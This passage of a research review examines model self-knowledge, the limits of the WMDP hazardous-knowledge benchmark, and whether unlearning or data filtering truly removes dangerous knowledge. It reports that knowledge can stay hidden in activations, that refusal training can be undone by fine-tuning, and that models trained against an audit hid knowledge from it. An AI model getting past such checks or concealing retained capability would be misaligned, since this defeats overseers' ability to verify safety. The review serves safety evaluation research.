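A familiar name can also lead a model to the wrong fact. Barack Obama's strong links with Chicago help a model complete a sentence about where he studied but may mislead it about where he was born. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors of two models by how much each answer depended on the name in the question. For Llama 3 8B, 1,406 wrong answers depended heavily on the name and 7,381 did not.

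Errors that depended heavily on the name looked much like correct recall in the model's activations. Detection methods separated them from correct answers with an AUC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. Training the model to decline worked on 82% of the errors that did not depend on the name, but on only 33% of those that did. Name-dependent errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular group of subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. A signal that a name is familiar cannot prevent these errors, because the name is familiar and the model has a strong association to draw on.

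An informal attempt at replication produced mixed results. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes copying feature activity specific to Michael Jordan into a prompt about Michael Batkin, which raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%. This is weak support for the Anthropic account, because the copied features probably carried information about basketball as well as familiarity. Removing 106 features shared by three famous names had less effect than removing 535 random features. The post presents this as a sign that recognition is spread over many features, but the comparison shows little because the random set was about five times as large.

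*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons tied to individual people and places, which respond to a name even when it is misspelled or in another language. Suppressing one disrupted the model's recall of facts about that subject in particular. The general known-name features in Gemma and Claude may therefore be only part of how models recognise names.

### Can a model report what it knows?

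An internal signal helps a user only if it affects the model's statements about its own knowledge. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested such statements in two ways. They had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly, before proposing an answer. Both methods worked fairly well, but the trained predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

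Asking a model directly can give worse results. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the known-name feature made it lean slightly further towards "yes". The familiarity signal therefore influences the model's answer, but not enough to make the answer accurate.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) let models either answer a question or delegate it, which avoided relying on their descriptions of themselves. For most of the models, earlier signs of uncertainty about a question predicted whether they would delegate it, even after controlling for superficial clues. The paper describes the metacognitive ability of recent leading models as rudimentary.

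Training can improve these judgements, but what the model learns depends on the topic. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) asked ten open-weight models how likely they were to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. The models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this confidence came from an added probe, not from the models' words.

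On questions close to the training topics, the trained models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On more distant questions, it mostly tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option over the others. Consistency and accuracy usually go together, but a model can also reliably pick the same wrong answer. The trained models often gave high confidence to such answers, as one would expect if they could not tell when a strong association was false.

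Learning new facts can make a model worse at judging what it knows. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven models on factual questions, then tested how well each could predict which questions it would get right. All seven answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at predicting their own success. In the worst case, the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to guessing. Further training on making these predictions left all seven better at it than they were originally, and they kept most of the new knowledge.

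This makes more sense if a model judges its knowledge from other cues, which it has to learn separately, than if it looks up the fact and checks whether it is there. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about the Anthropic account. Since the check for a known name appears to work separately from fact retrieval, a model can answer questions about its own knowledge without examining it.

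### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they give a wrong answer when they could have admitted ignorance. Its test asks factual questions from fields including law, health and software engineering. What it calls the hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The other published scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 imply a much higher rate of about 69%.

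These differences do not show which model has the most knowledge. The test also gives a net score, which is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, out of the 32% it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and 11% rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. It got fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.1 but declined a much larger share of the ones it did not get right.

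A low rate doesn't prove good self-knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Some of the wrong answers are probably false associations of the kind Cheang and colleagues describe, rather than ordinary guesses. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar division among models asked to identify people. Some often declined, while others always produced a confident biography, whether or not it was of the right person.

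### Familiar vocabulary and usable detail

A model that uses the terms of a specialist subject fluently may know a great deal about it or very little. Familiarity often comes with correct facts. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, found that three commercial models each recognised between 93% and 99% of 995 widely viewed public figures. When one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, filled in details about these people that a text had left out, 98.6% of the details were correct. The smallest Bielik model also registered famous names as familiar but got most of the biographies wrong.

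A refusal or a wrong answer also does not show that the detail is absent. Gemma's refusals depended partly on whether the question was about a person or a city, and the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested often failed to recall facts they could complete in context. To find out whether a model can supply a particular detail, a tester has to ask for it in more than one way and check the answers against a reliable source. Most of these experiments used the names of people, places and works, so applying their results to technical vocabulary is an inference. It seems a safe one here, because the claim is only that a model's familiarity with a term does not show whether it can supply the detail.

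## What does a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge measure?

Researchers often test models for hazardous knowledge with WMDP, which shows the model each right answer alongside three wrong ones. A high score means the model can often pick out the right answer, though it might not be able to produce it without seeing the options. The score also depends on how the questions are written, how the tester determines the model's choice, and what text the model was trained on.

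### How WMDP works

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to build a public test that anyone could use without learning anything dangerous. The published version has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is close to it or forms part of it. Li and colleagues left out the questions that experts flagged as sensitive.

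Li and colleagues kept 122 of the sensitive biosecurity questions as a private test. Two models had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the private ones. But both sets are multiple choice, so the comparison does not show that a model with a high score can explain or do anything dangerous. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but warn that a model with a high score may be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary steps.

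In the original scoring method, the model writes nothing. The tester gives it a question with four options labelled A to D and compares the probabilities it assigns to the four letters as the next token:

chosen answer = the letter with the highest P(letter | question and options)

The tester records whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, even if all four are unlikely. If a model gives the letters 3%, 2%, 1% and 1%, it would almost certainly write something else, but the tester still records the first letter as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on average.

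Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-made version of the test, has the model write the letter of its chosen answer instead. Both methods test recognition, since the prompt includes the right answer among the choices.

### Answering without the question

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data with and without texts about hazardous biology. To compare the models, they needed to know how much of a WMDP score came from knowing biology. They found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, while their model trained on the unfiltered data got 53%.

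O'Brien and colleagues then gave three larger models the options without the questions. The models chose the right answer 55%, 51% and 50% of the time, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. The researchers removed the 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. Their figures imply that the same three models, still without the questions, would score 34%, 29% and 27% on this subset, which removes most of their advantage over guessing.

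However, the removed questions still tested some knowledge of biology. Some options are complete statements, and a model that knows the subject may recognise the true one without seeing the question. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data lowered accuracy on the removed questions from 73% to 49%, a much larger drop than on the robust subset, from 43% to 35%. The robust subset is harder to answer using shortcuts, but it probably leaves out some questions that test real knowledge.

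O'Brien and colleagues also made a fill-in version. They dropped 197 questions that make little sense without the options, which left 1,076. The tester shows the model only the question, then computes the loss of each of the four answers separately. The answer with the lowest loss per token counts as the model's choice. The table gives the percentage of right answers on each set.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable ones | Robust subset (868) | Fill-in version (1,076) |
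|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 | 79.5 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 86.7 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

With the usual correction for guessing, Llama 3.1 8B recognised 63% of the answers on the full test, 53% on the robust subset and 28% on the fill-in version. The fill-in version also tests recognition rather than recall, because the tester supplies all four answers and ranks them, so the model never has to produce one. It is harder because the model cannot compare the options or rule any out.

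Some of the drop from 65% to 46% may come from correct answers with unusual wording, which raises the loss regardless of what the model knows. Some may also come from the different selection of questions.

Even the ranking of the models depends on the question format. Llama 3.1 8B beat Tulu 3 8B by about three points on both the full test and the robust subset, but trailed it by 3.5 points on the fill-in version. Gemma 3 4B scored well above the unfiltered model when the prompt included the answer options, but the two were level when it didn't. With about a thousand questions, chance can move a score by a point or two, so a three-point lead in one format is weak evidence that one model knows more than another.

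### When a low score is misleading

A model may score near 25% because it lacks the knowledge, or because it cannot match answers to letters, refuses to reply or no longer works properly.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered model scored lower because it had too little practice with multiple choice. They trained it and the unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that might teach hazardous biology. Both models gained about two points on the robust subset. The gap between them stayed at nearly ten points, so lack of practice does not explain the lower score.

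When models write out their answers, testers also have to deal with badly formatted replies and refusals. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers safety tests of Meta's open-weight coding model, notes that two of the four models tested sometimes answered in the wrong format. Meta used another language model to extract their choices before scoring; otherwise, some right answers would have counted as wrong. One of the other models refused 0.6% of the WMDP biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, too few to matter much.

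Damage to the model is a bigger problem after unlearning. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to a model with 7 billion weights, its WMDP biology score fell from 66% to 29%. Its score on the virology questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, also fell, from 52% to 23%, slightly below chance. They acknowledge that the method removed introductory knowledge they wanted to keep, a loss that could not have been detected from the WMDP score alone.

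Scoring by letter probabilities can also hide the fact that a model is broken, because a model that writes gibberish still has a most probable letter. A higher score after unlearning therefore may not mean that the removed knowledge has come back. In a small study posted on a forum, the author altered two unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B in ways that raised their WMDP scores, then had them write out answers to questions where their choice had changed. The models' reasoning supported 40% of the recovered answers from one model and 47% from the other. For the rest, the text contradicted the chosen option or was irrelevant to it.

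Even on questions that the two models had answered correctly all along, only 60% to 63% of the written answers were sound. Some of the bad reasoning therefore came from lasting damage to the models rather than lucky guesses. Either way, the rise in the WMDP score overstated how much the models could explain.

### Questions that the removed texts do not cover

In a typical unlearning experiment, researchers train a model to lose the content of a "forget corpus" of texts on hazardous subjects, then check whether its WMDP score falls towards 25%. This check makes sense only if the corpus contains what the questions test. Li and colleagues included the papers behind the biology questions in the biology corpus, but they collected the cybersecurity corpus by searching GitHub for keywords.

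*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) searched each corpus for distinctive words from the right answers and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions, but for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. A shared word does not mean the corpus teaches the answer. Hu and colleagues examined the first five cybersecurity matches and judged four to be coincidences. In the fifth, the corpus taught a similar pattern from which a model might work out the answer.

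From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpus teaches the answers to only 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. But they examined only five matches, which is far too few for such an estimate. One of the five was real, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%, so the corpus could cover anywhere from almost none of the questions to a third of them. The search also ignored words of fewer than seven characters, so it may have missed some real overlap. The mismatch in cybersecurity is still probably large, though its exact size is unknown. They did not examine any biology matches, but the overlap there is likely to be much greater, given where the corpus came from.

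A model that had forgotten everything in the cybersecurity corpus could therefore still answer many of the questions by drawing on other training data or reasoning about code. If an unlearning method pushes the cybersecurity score down to 25%, it has probably affected much more than what the corpus taught. Hu and colleagues have some interest in blaming the benchmark, since their own method lowered the score by only 3 to 5 points. Their distinction is still useful, because the questions can help show whether a model is capable in cybersecurity but are a poor test of whether it has forgotten particular texts.

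Other researchers still use WMDP accuracy to measure forgetting. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents the benchmark as a test of how well unlearning suppresses a model's generation of hazardous content, but measures this by accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. A model could do badly on those questions and still generate hazardous text, or do well and generate none.

### Earlier exposure to the questions

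WMDP has been public since March 2024, so newer models may have trained on copies of it. Such a model could score higher without being able to reproduce a single question. Suppose it gives a wrong letter a probability of 30% and the right letter 29%, and training on the question and its answer raises the right letter's probability to 31%. That small gain in familiarity changes the model's choice from wrong to right but adds hardly anything the model could write out.

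The effect may be small. Banaei and colleagues found that even eight readings of a scientific paper made each token only about 1.17 times as likely on average, which would change only close choices. The effect on an answer letter could be larger, because Ilić and colleagues found that fine-tuning has most of its effect where the model's prediction is wrong, and on a test those are the questions it would otherwise miss.

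Neither experiment used test questions. A direct measurement of the effect of exposure to them would compare two models trained in the same way, except that only one read the questions. O'Brien and colleagues' practice experiment taught the models the multiple-choice format with different questions, so the two-point gain estimates the benefit of practice with the format. Exposure to the actual questions could add to that gain.

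Models also don't need to have seen WMDP in training to score as well as they do when the questions are hidden. Llama 3.3 70B, which scored highest in that test, has a reported training cut-off of December 2023, three months before WMDP appeared.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. They deliberately included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions in the training data, so a high WMDP score would have meant little afterwards. They used other tests to measure the result.

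### Other tests in developers' reports

Meta still uses WMDP, but alongside tests in other formats. It tested its Code World Model and three other open-weight models, all of which wrote their answers and could reason first. Their scores on WMDP biology ranged from 78% to 86%, with Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b almost tied for the highest. But when the models had to find mistakes in laboratory protocols and describe them in their own words, gpt-oss-120b scored 25% and Llama 4 Maverick 16%. The Code World Model scored lowest on WMDP biology but did better than Qwen3-Coder on the protocols, 18% to 12.5%.

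The two tests differ in content and difficulty as well as format, so the drop from about 80% to about 20% does not measure the gap between recognition and recall. The changes in how the models rank are more informative, because they show that models with the same WMDP score can differ a lot in how well they apply what they know.

In cybersecurity, the model with the highest WMDP score solved the fewest challenges from hacking competitions. Llama 4 Maverick scored 70.5% on WMDP and solved 7 of 40 challenges, with ten attempts at each. gpt-oss-120b had the lowest WMDP score, 61.4%, and solved the most challenges, 11. The difference of four challenges could be luck, but the WMDP scores did not predict it.

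Meta also used multi-select questions, which have several right options. On the company's test of practical laboratory knowledge, the Code World Model got 69.5% of the ordinary multiple-choice questions right but only 28.7% of the multi-select ones. The model could score this much lower without having less knowledge of the second set. If each question had four options and the model classified each option correctly 73% of the time, it would get all four right only 28% of the time. Multi-select scores are lower partly because each question has more possible wrong answers, which also makes guessing much less effective.

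Wallace and colleagues relied more on written answers. One of their tests requires long answers to questions about biological threats, and another language model grades these answers against detailed criteria. Human experts scored about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, but a version trained not to refuse eventually outscored the experts. A free-response score therefore depends on whether the model refuses as well as on its knowledge, and a score of zero may mean only that the safety training works.

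Another of their tests, ProtocolQA, has been used in both formats. It asks about errors in published laboratory protocols. The questions are multiple choice in Meta's report, but Wallace and colleagues rewrote them to require short answers, and gpt-oss stayed below the expert level of 54% even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues also blocked websites where a model with web access could have looked up the protocols. With web access, a score reflects what a model can find as well as what its weights contain.

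To limit the effect of earlier exposure, Wallace and colleagues built a further test from 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not online. For each protocol, the scientists wrote three questions in which a step might have gone wrong, and the model had to work out the problem. A model can't answer such questions by remembering the protocol, although it may remember similar ones. Wallace and colleagues also used two recognition tests, an ordinary multiple-choice test of practical knowledge and a multi-select test about working with pathogens.

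### Which claims each format can support

| Format | What a high score supports | Other reasons for a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Four options, one right | The model can recognise answers in the subject, if it does much worse without the questions | Damage to the model, trouble with the format, refusals |
| Fill-in version with four supplied answers | The model finds the right answer more probable than the wrong ones, without comparing them | Unusual wording of the right answer |
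| Multi-select | The model can judge several options on the same question correctly | One misjudged option makes the whole answer wrong |
| Short or long written answers | The model can supply the information when asked | Refusals, grading errors, a question that gives too weak a cue |
| Troubleshooting with unpublished protocols | The model can apply what it knows to a problem it has not read about | Weak reasoning despite knowing the relevant facts |

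A WMDP score near 25% is not enough to show that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. The model should also do well on harmless questions in the same format, which would make it less likely that the low score comes from damage to the model or trouble with the format, and it should fail when testers ask for the hazardous information in other ways. None of these tests measures what a person achieves with the model's answers, so a claim that the model would help someone do harm needs different evidence.

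## What is left after hazardous knowledge is unlearned or filtered out?

When a model gives no useful answer about a hazardous subject, it may be withholding an answer it has learned. It may instead be unable to produce the answer but still able to recognise it, or unable to do either, or it may never have learned the answer at all. The difference matters because rewording the request can be enough to recover an answer the model withheld, but not one it never learned.

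| Outcome | What testers see | What they could mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines to say it | Refusals or deliberately wrong answers, although some other request brings the answer out | An honest "I don't know" |
| The model cannot produce it | Wrong answers to open questions, but better than chance when the options are shown | Questions that give too weak a cue |
| The model cannot recognise it | Choices at chance level, and no lower loss on the right answer, while other abilities are intact | Trouble with the format of the test |
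| The model never learned it | The same as when the model cannot recognise it | Successful unlearning |

No test of the finished model's answers can separate the bottom two rows. Testers need to know what the model was trained on, or to compare it with a never-exposed control, which is a model trained the same way but without the material in question. Unlearning is meant to make a model behave like this control, while data filtering is meant to produce one from the start.

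### The "Who's Harry Potter" model

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a chat version of Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books by training it further on text that replaced the stories' details with generic content. They had GPT-4 judge how well the model completed Harry Potter material, and named the score "Familiarity". The unlearned model, known as "Who's Harry Potter", scored 77% lower than the original.

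This metric measures production, since a model scores well by writing text full of the right names and events. Despite its name, it has little to do with familiarity as psychologists use the word. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, suspected that it made the unlearning method look more effective than it was, because the method had trained the model to avoid exactly those words.

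On short-answer trivia questions, the unlearned model did better than the original. When the models had to choose between two answers, the gap between them was far smaller than their Familiarity scores suggested. For easy questions, probes read the right answer from the unlearned model's activations as accurately as from the original's. Adding some context about the books to the prompt also raised the unlearned model's Familiarity score.

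The model does not fit any row of the table. It had largely stopped writing in the books' terms, but it could still recall facts about them when asked. The method also damaged knowledge outside the books, lowering the model's scores on English mythology and on the production of the Harry Potter films. A developer who relied on Familiarity alone would have missed both problems.

### Reading the internal states of unlearned models

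In 2026, several groups examined the internals of unlearned models and reached opposite conclusions. Two unlearning methods appear in most of this work. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, pushes a model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction while trying to leave its activations on other text unchanged. NPO, or negative preference optimisation, trains a model to treat unwanted answers as ones to reject.

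Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that these and similar methods mostly hide what a model knows. They trained a decoder for each layer of a model, replacing the final step that turns activations into words, and used it to answer questions from that layer's activations. After unlearning with NPO, a model answered 2004 when asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, but a decoder three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005.

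They found the same pattern with invented authors, news articles and WMDP's biology questions, which they rewrote to require free-form answers. RMU had looked best on the original multiple-choice version, where a lower score means more forgetting. It scored 31%, and NPO scored about 42%. But the decoders recovered more from the RMU model than from the NPO model.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model can hide information in this way. The final step gives each possible token a score s and turns the scores into probabilities. With two tokens, adding the same amount c to both scores changes nothing:

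e^(s₁ + c) / (e^(s₁ + c) + e^(s₂ + c)) = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

If some information in the activations changes every token's score by the same amount, it has no effect on what the model writes, however much of it there is. The proof shows that information can be hidden this way, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular unlearning method hides it.

Dingeto got nearly the opposite result with the test adapted from police work, which uses a simple linear readout of the activations. In Gemma 2 9B, RMU lowered the readout's accuracy from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers the model had never known. In versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that other researchers had put through unlearning, accuracy fell from 85% to 36% after RMU and 38% after NPO. For models trained to hide answers they knew, accuracy mostly stayed between 85% and 93%, so the readout can distinguish an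 answer the model is withholding from one the readout cannot find.

The result was less clear for a third model, Zephyr 7B, whose accuracy fell from 91% to 46% after RMU and to 51% after NPO. Unlearning also affected neighbouring subjects. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma, the readout for biology fell from 91% to 68%.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also audited unlearning, covering 398 published models and eight methods. It used TOFU, a benchmark in which models first learn about invented authors and then unlearn some of them. Each question pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name. For questions on which the model did not write the name, the audit checked whether any part of it was among the ten words that the activations in the middle and later layers most strongly suggested.

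Because the authors are invented, Song and colleagues had a never-exposed control, a model that had learned only about the other authors. They placed each unlearned model on a scale between this control and the original:

access = (unlearned model's rate − control's rate) / (original's rate − control's rate)

A score of 0 means the forgotten names are no more available than in the control, and 1 means they are as available as before unlearning. The median was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above the control. The main version of this score measures only the availability of names, so a high value may show only that an author's identity still comes up, without any facts about them.

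### Why the audits disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how strongly researchers apply a method. In the 398 models, the median access score was 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO, but scores varied widely within each method, with some RMU models scoring as low as 0.05. Dingeto's cleanest result comes from a single RMU run, and nothing suggests that it is typical. RMU can erase knowledge in some models and hide it in others.

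A trained decoder can also use more complicated patterns than a linear readout, which finds information only if it lies along a simple direction in the activations. RMU deliberately disturbs those activations. Both groups tested Zephyr 7B on WMDP biology, and their results for it are closer than their conclusions suggest, since Dingeto's readout also found more in that model than in the other unlearned models.

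Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show both problems in a network small enough to trace by hand, which compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature. When the first part of the network was kept fixed during this training, restoring a single number raised the AUC for detecting the feature from 0.51 to 0.82, so the network still held a usable signal that its output had not shown. A different change made the output larger but lowered the AUC to 0.16, because the network now produced that output mostly when the feature was absent, so a larger output does not by itself show that knowledge has been recovered. When the whole network could change, a linear probe did little better than chance, but more flexible probes still found traces of the feature. Results from a network this small cannot show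 how often either problem occurs in a language model.

More powerful decoders can learn the answers themselves. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained theirs on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested them on the rest. If questions about the same author fell on both sides of the split, a decoder could have picked up something about that author in training. They mainly compare a decoder's answers with the unlearned model's own output. That comparison does not show how well the same decoder would do on a model that never learned the material, so some of what they count as leakage may be what the decoder learned in training.

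Finally, the papers define erasure differently. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay the same, even if light retraining may still restore some of it. Reisizadeh and colleagues also require that nobody can recover it from the activations. A model could easily meet the first definition and fail the second.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured what remains after unlearning by using loss, which requires no trained readout. They taught small models two sets of made-up facts and then tried to remove one set. For each model, they also trained a control on the same data without that set. Researchers often judge unlearning by how closely a model matches such a control on the wording used in training. Models that passed this test still recognised the forgotten facts when they were paraphrased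 in new ways. Their loss on these paraphrases was 2.82 lower than on facts they had never learned, equivalent to a factor of about 17 in probability.

Methods that train on particular sentences, including NPO, tended to suppress only those sentences, and 77% to 87% of the resulting models showed clear signs of the facts they were meant to forget when tested with other wordings. Methods that edit the weights more directly made models forget the facts across wordings but damaged their knowledge of facts they were meant to keep. Of all 820 unlearned models, 322 showed no clear sign of the target facts, but only 28% of those 322 were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent.

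| Audit | What it reads | Models and material | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | Answers written by a trained decoder | Three models of 1 to 7 billion weights; invented authors, news, WMDP biology | Mainly the model's own output | Much forgotten material still recoverable |
| Dingeto | The option that a linear readout picks | Three models of 7 to 9 billion weights; WMDP | Questions the model never knew | At or near the unknown level in two models, only partly in the third |
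| Song and colleagues | Forgotten names suggested by the activations | 398 unlearned models; invented authors | A never-exposed control | 85% above the control |
| Yang and Yeung | Loss on new paraphrases | Nine models of up to 1.7 billion weights; made-up facts | Facts never learned, and a never-exposed control | Models that pass the usual test still recognise the facts |

Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that typical unlearning leaves traces a good test can find, but they do not show that erasure is impossible. The most thoroughly unlearned models come close to their controls, at least for invented facts learned in a short stage of further training. Facts that appeared many times in pretraining may be harder to remove.

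### Can an audit predict which facts return?

Song and colleagues retrained a sample of the unlearned models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They counted an answer as revived if it had been mostly missing before retraining and regained at least half of its original score. They gave the control the same retraining and subtracted its revival rate from each model's.

For whole models, higher access scores in the audit helped predict greater recovery. The correlation was 0.35 across all models and averaged 0.45 within each unlearning method. The within-method figure rose to 0.71 with a version of the score that also counted words from the answers. The correlation was only 0.18 among models that had passed the standard test of forgetting, which are the ones a developer would be most likely to release.

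The audit was almost useless for individual facts. The version of the score chosen in advance had an AUC of 0.504 for predicting which answers would return, barely better than guessing. The model's probability for the answer did a little better, at 0.58. Adding the audit to the other predictors improved the AUC by 0.0002.

They propose that unlearning often blocks a route that many facts share but leaves the facts in place. Retraining on a few authors reopens the route, and which answers come back then depends mainly on the retraining. The experiments do not test this explanation directly, but both results fit it. In practice, an audit can show that a model is likely to regain forgotten material, but not that one particular dangerous fact is gone.

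The audit also stopped working when it became a training target. Song and colleagues trained models to lower their access scores, which fell from 0.67 to 0.55. Yet retraining revived 39% of the answers in those models, compared with 28% in models without this extra training. The extra training had apparently hidden the names from the audit. By contrast, the RMU models that an independent measure rated as deeply unlearned regained nothing, while those it rated as shallowly unlearned regained about 70%.

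### Leaving the documents out

Filtering avoids leaving hidden hazardous knowledge in the model, provided the filter catches the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they had a language model list key terms from the biology corpus that accompanies WMDP, and they flagged any training document that contained at least two of them.

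The stricter filter dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a final stage on selected text. A milder filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a trained classifier and dropped only about 5%. Training for the filtered models repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the amount of training equal. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of unrelated abilities.

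The filtered models scored at chance on the fill-in version of WMDP and somewhat better than chance on ordinary multiple choice, where shortcuts and general knowledge of biology help. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts the activations hazardous text produces. Circuit breaking worked slightly better on multiple choice, and filtering worked slightly better on the fill-in version.

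The two approaches differed far more after further training. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on scientific text related to the hazardous subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards.

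They concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run many more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. Their models were also weaker than other open models of the same size, and they tested hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions.

Filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, even though they lacked the facts themselves. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with text supplied in the prompt.

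O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with false information about the hazardous subject to the training data, expecting the filtered models to do even worse. Further training on such documents often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more attuned to biological concepts, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions. If so, a model can score higher on a recognition test after training on text that was written to mislead it.

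### What a filtered model can still tell apart

Later experiments use medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because small models can learn enough of it to measure. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing individual medical tokens. An unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest models trained with document filtering, and 7,000 times less to match the largest trained with token filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

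The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. When asked open questions, they used medical vocabulary, but almost always wrongly. One wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

Yet probes could separate medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. The filtered models did poorly on the finer distinction between text on neurology and text on infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the probe detects the difference between the kind of text a model was trained on and the kind it was not. A model can thus represent a subject as unfamiliar even though it contains almost no knowledge of it.

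A model trained with token filtering could still learn when to refuse. After training to decline medical questions, it declined new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not start refusing ordinary requests. A model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. A model may therefore refuse a question whose answer it never learned, so a refusal is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

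The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences now available for open-weight models, but notes that research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities, so it is hard to know what to remove. Evidence from other kinds of model is more limited. Developers of some biological models already leave viral genomes or proteins out of the training data, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) says that no one had tested how well such models resist later training before its own experiments.

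### What relearning proves

Quick relearning does not by itself prove that an unlearned model retained the material, though researchers often treat it as proof. Lynch and colleagues, for example, retrained the unlearned model "Who's Harry Potter" on excerpts from the books, and its Familiarity score came close to the original model's. But the excerpts were full of the names and events that raise this score, so a model with no knowledge of Harry Potter would also have improved. Without such a model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from memory.

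The news articles in Reisizadeh and colleagues' study show that retraining can add material. The original model scored 56 on reproducing the articles. After unlearning by two of the methods and brief retraining on some of the articles, the models scored 73 and 79, higher than the original, so at least part of the gain probably came from the retraining itself.

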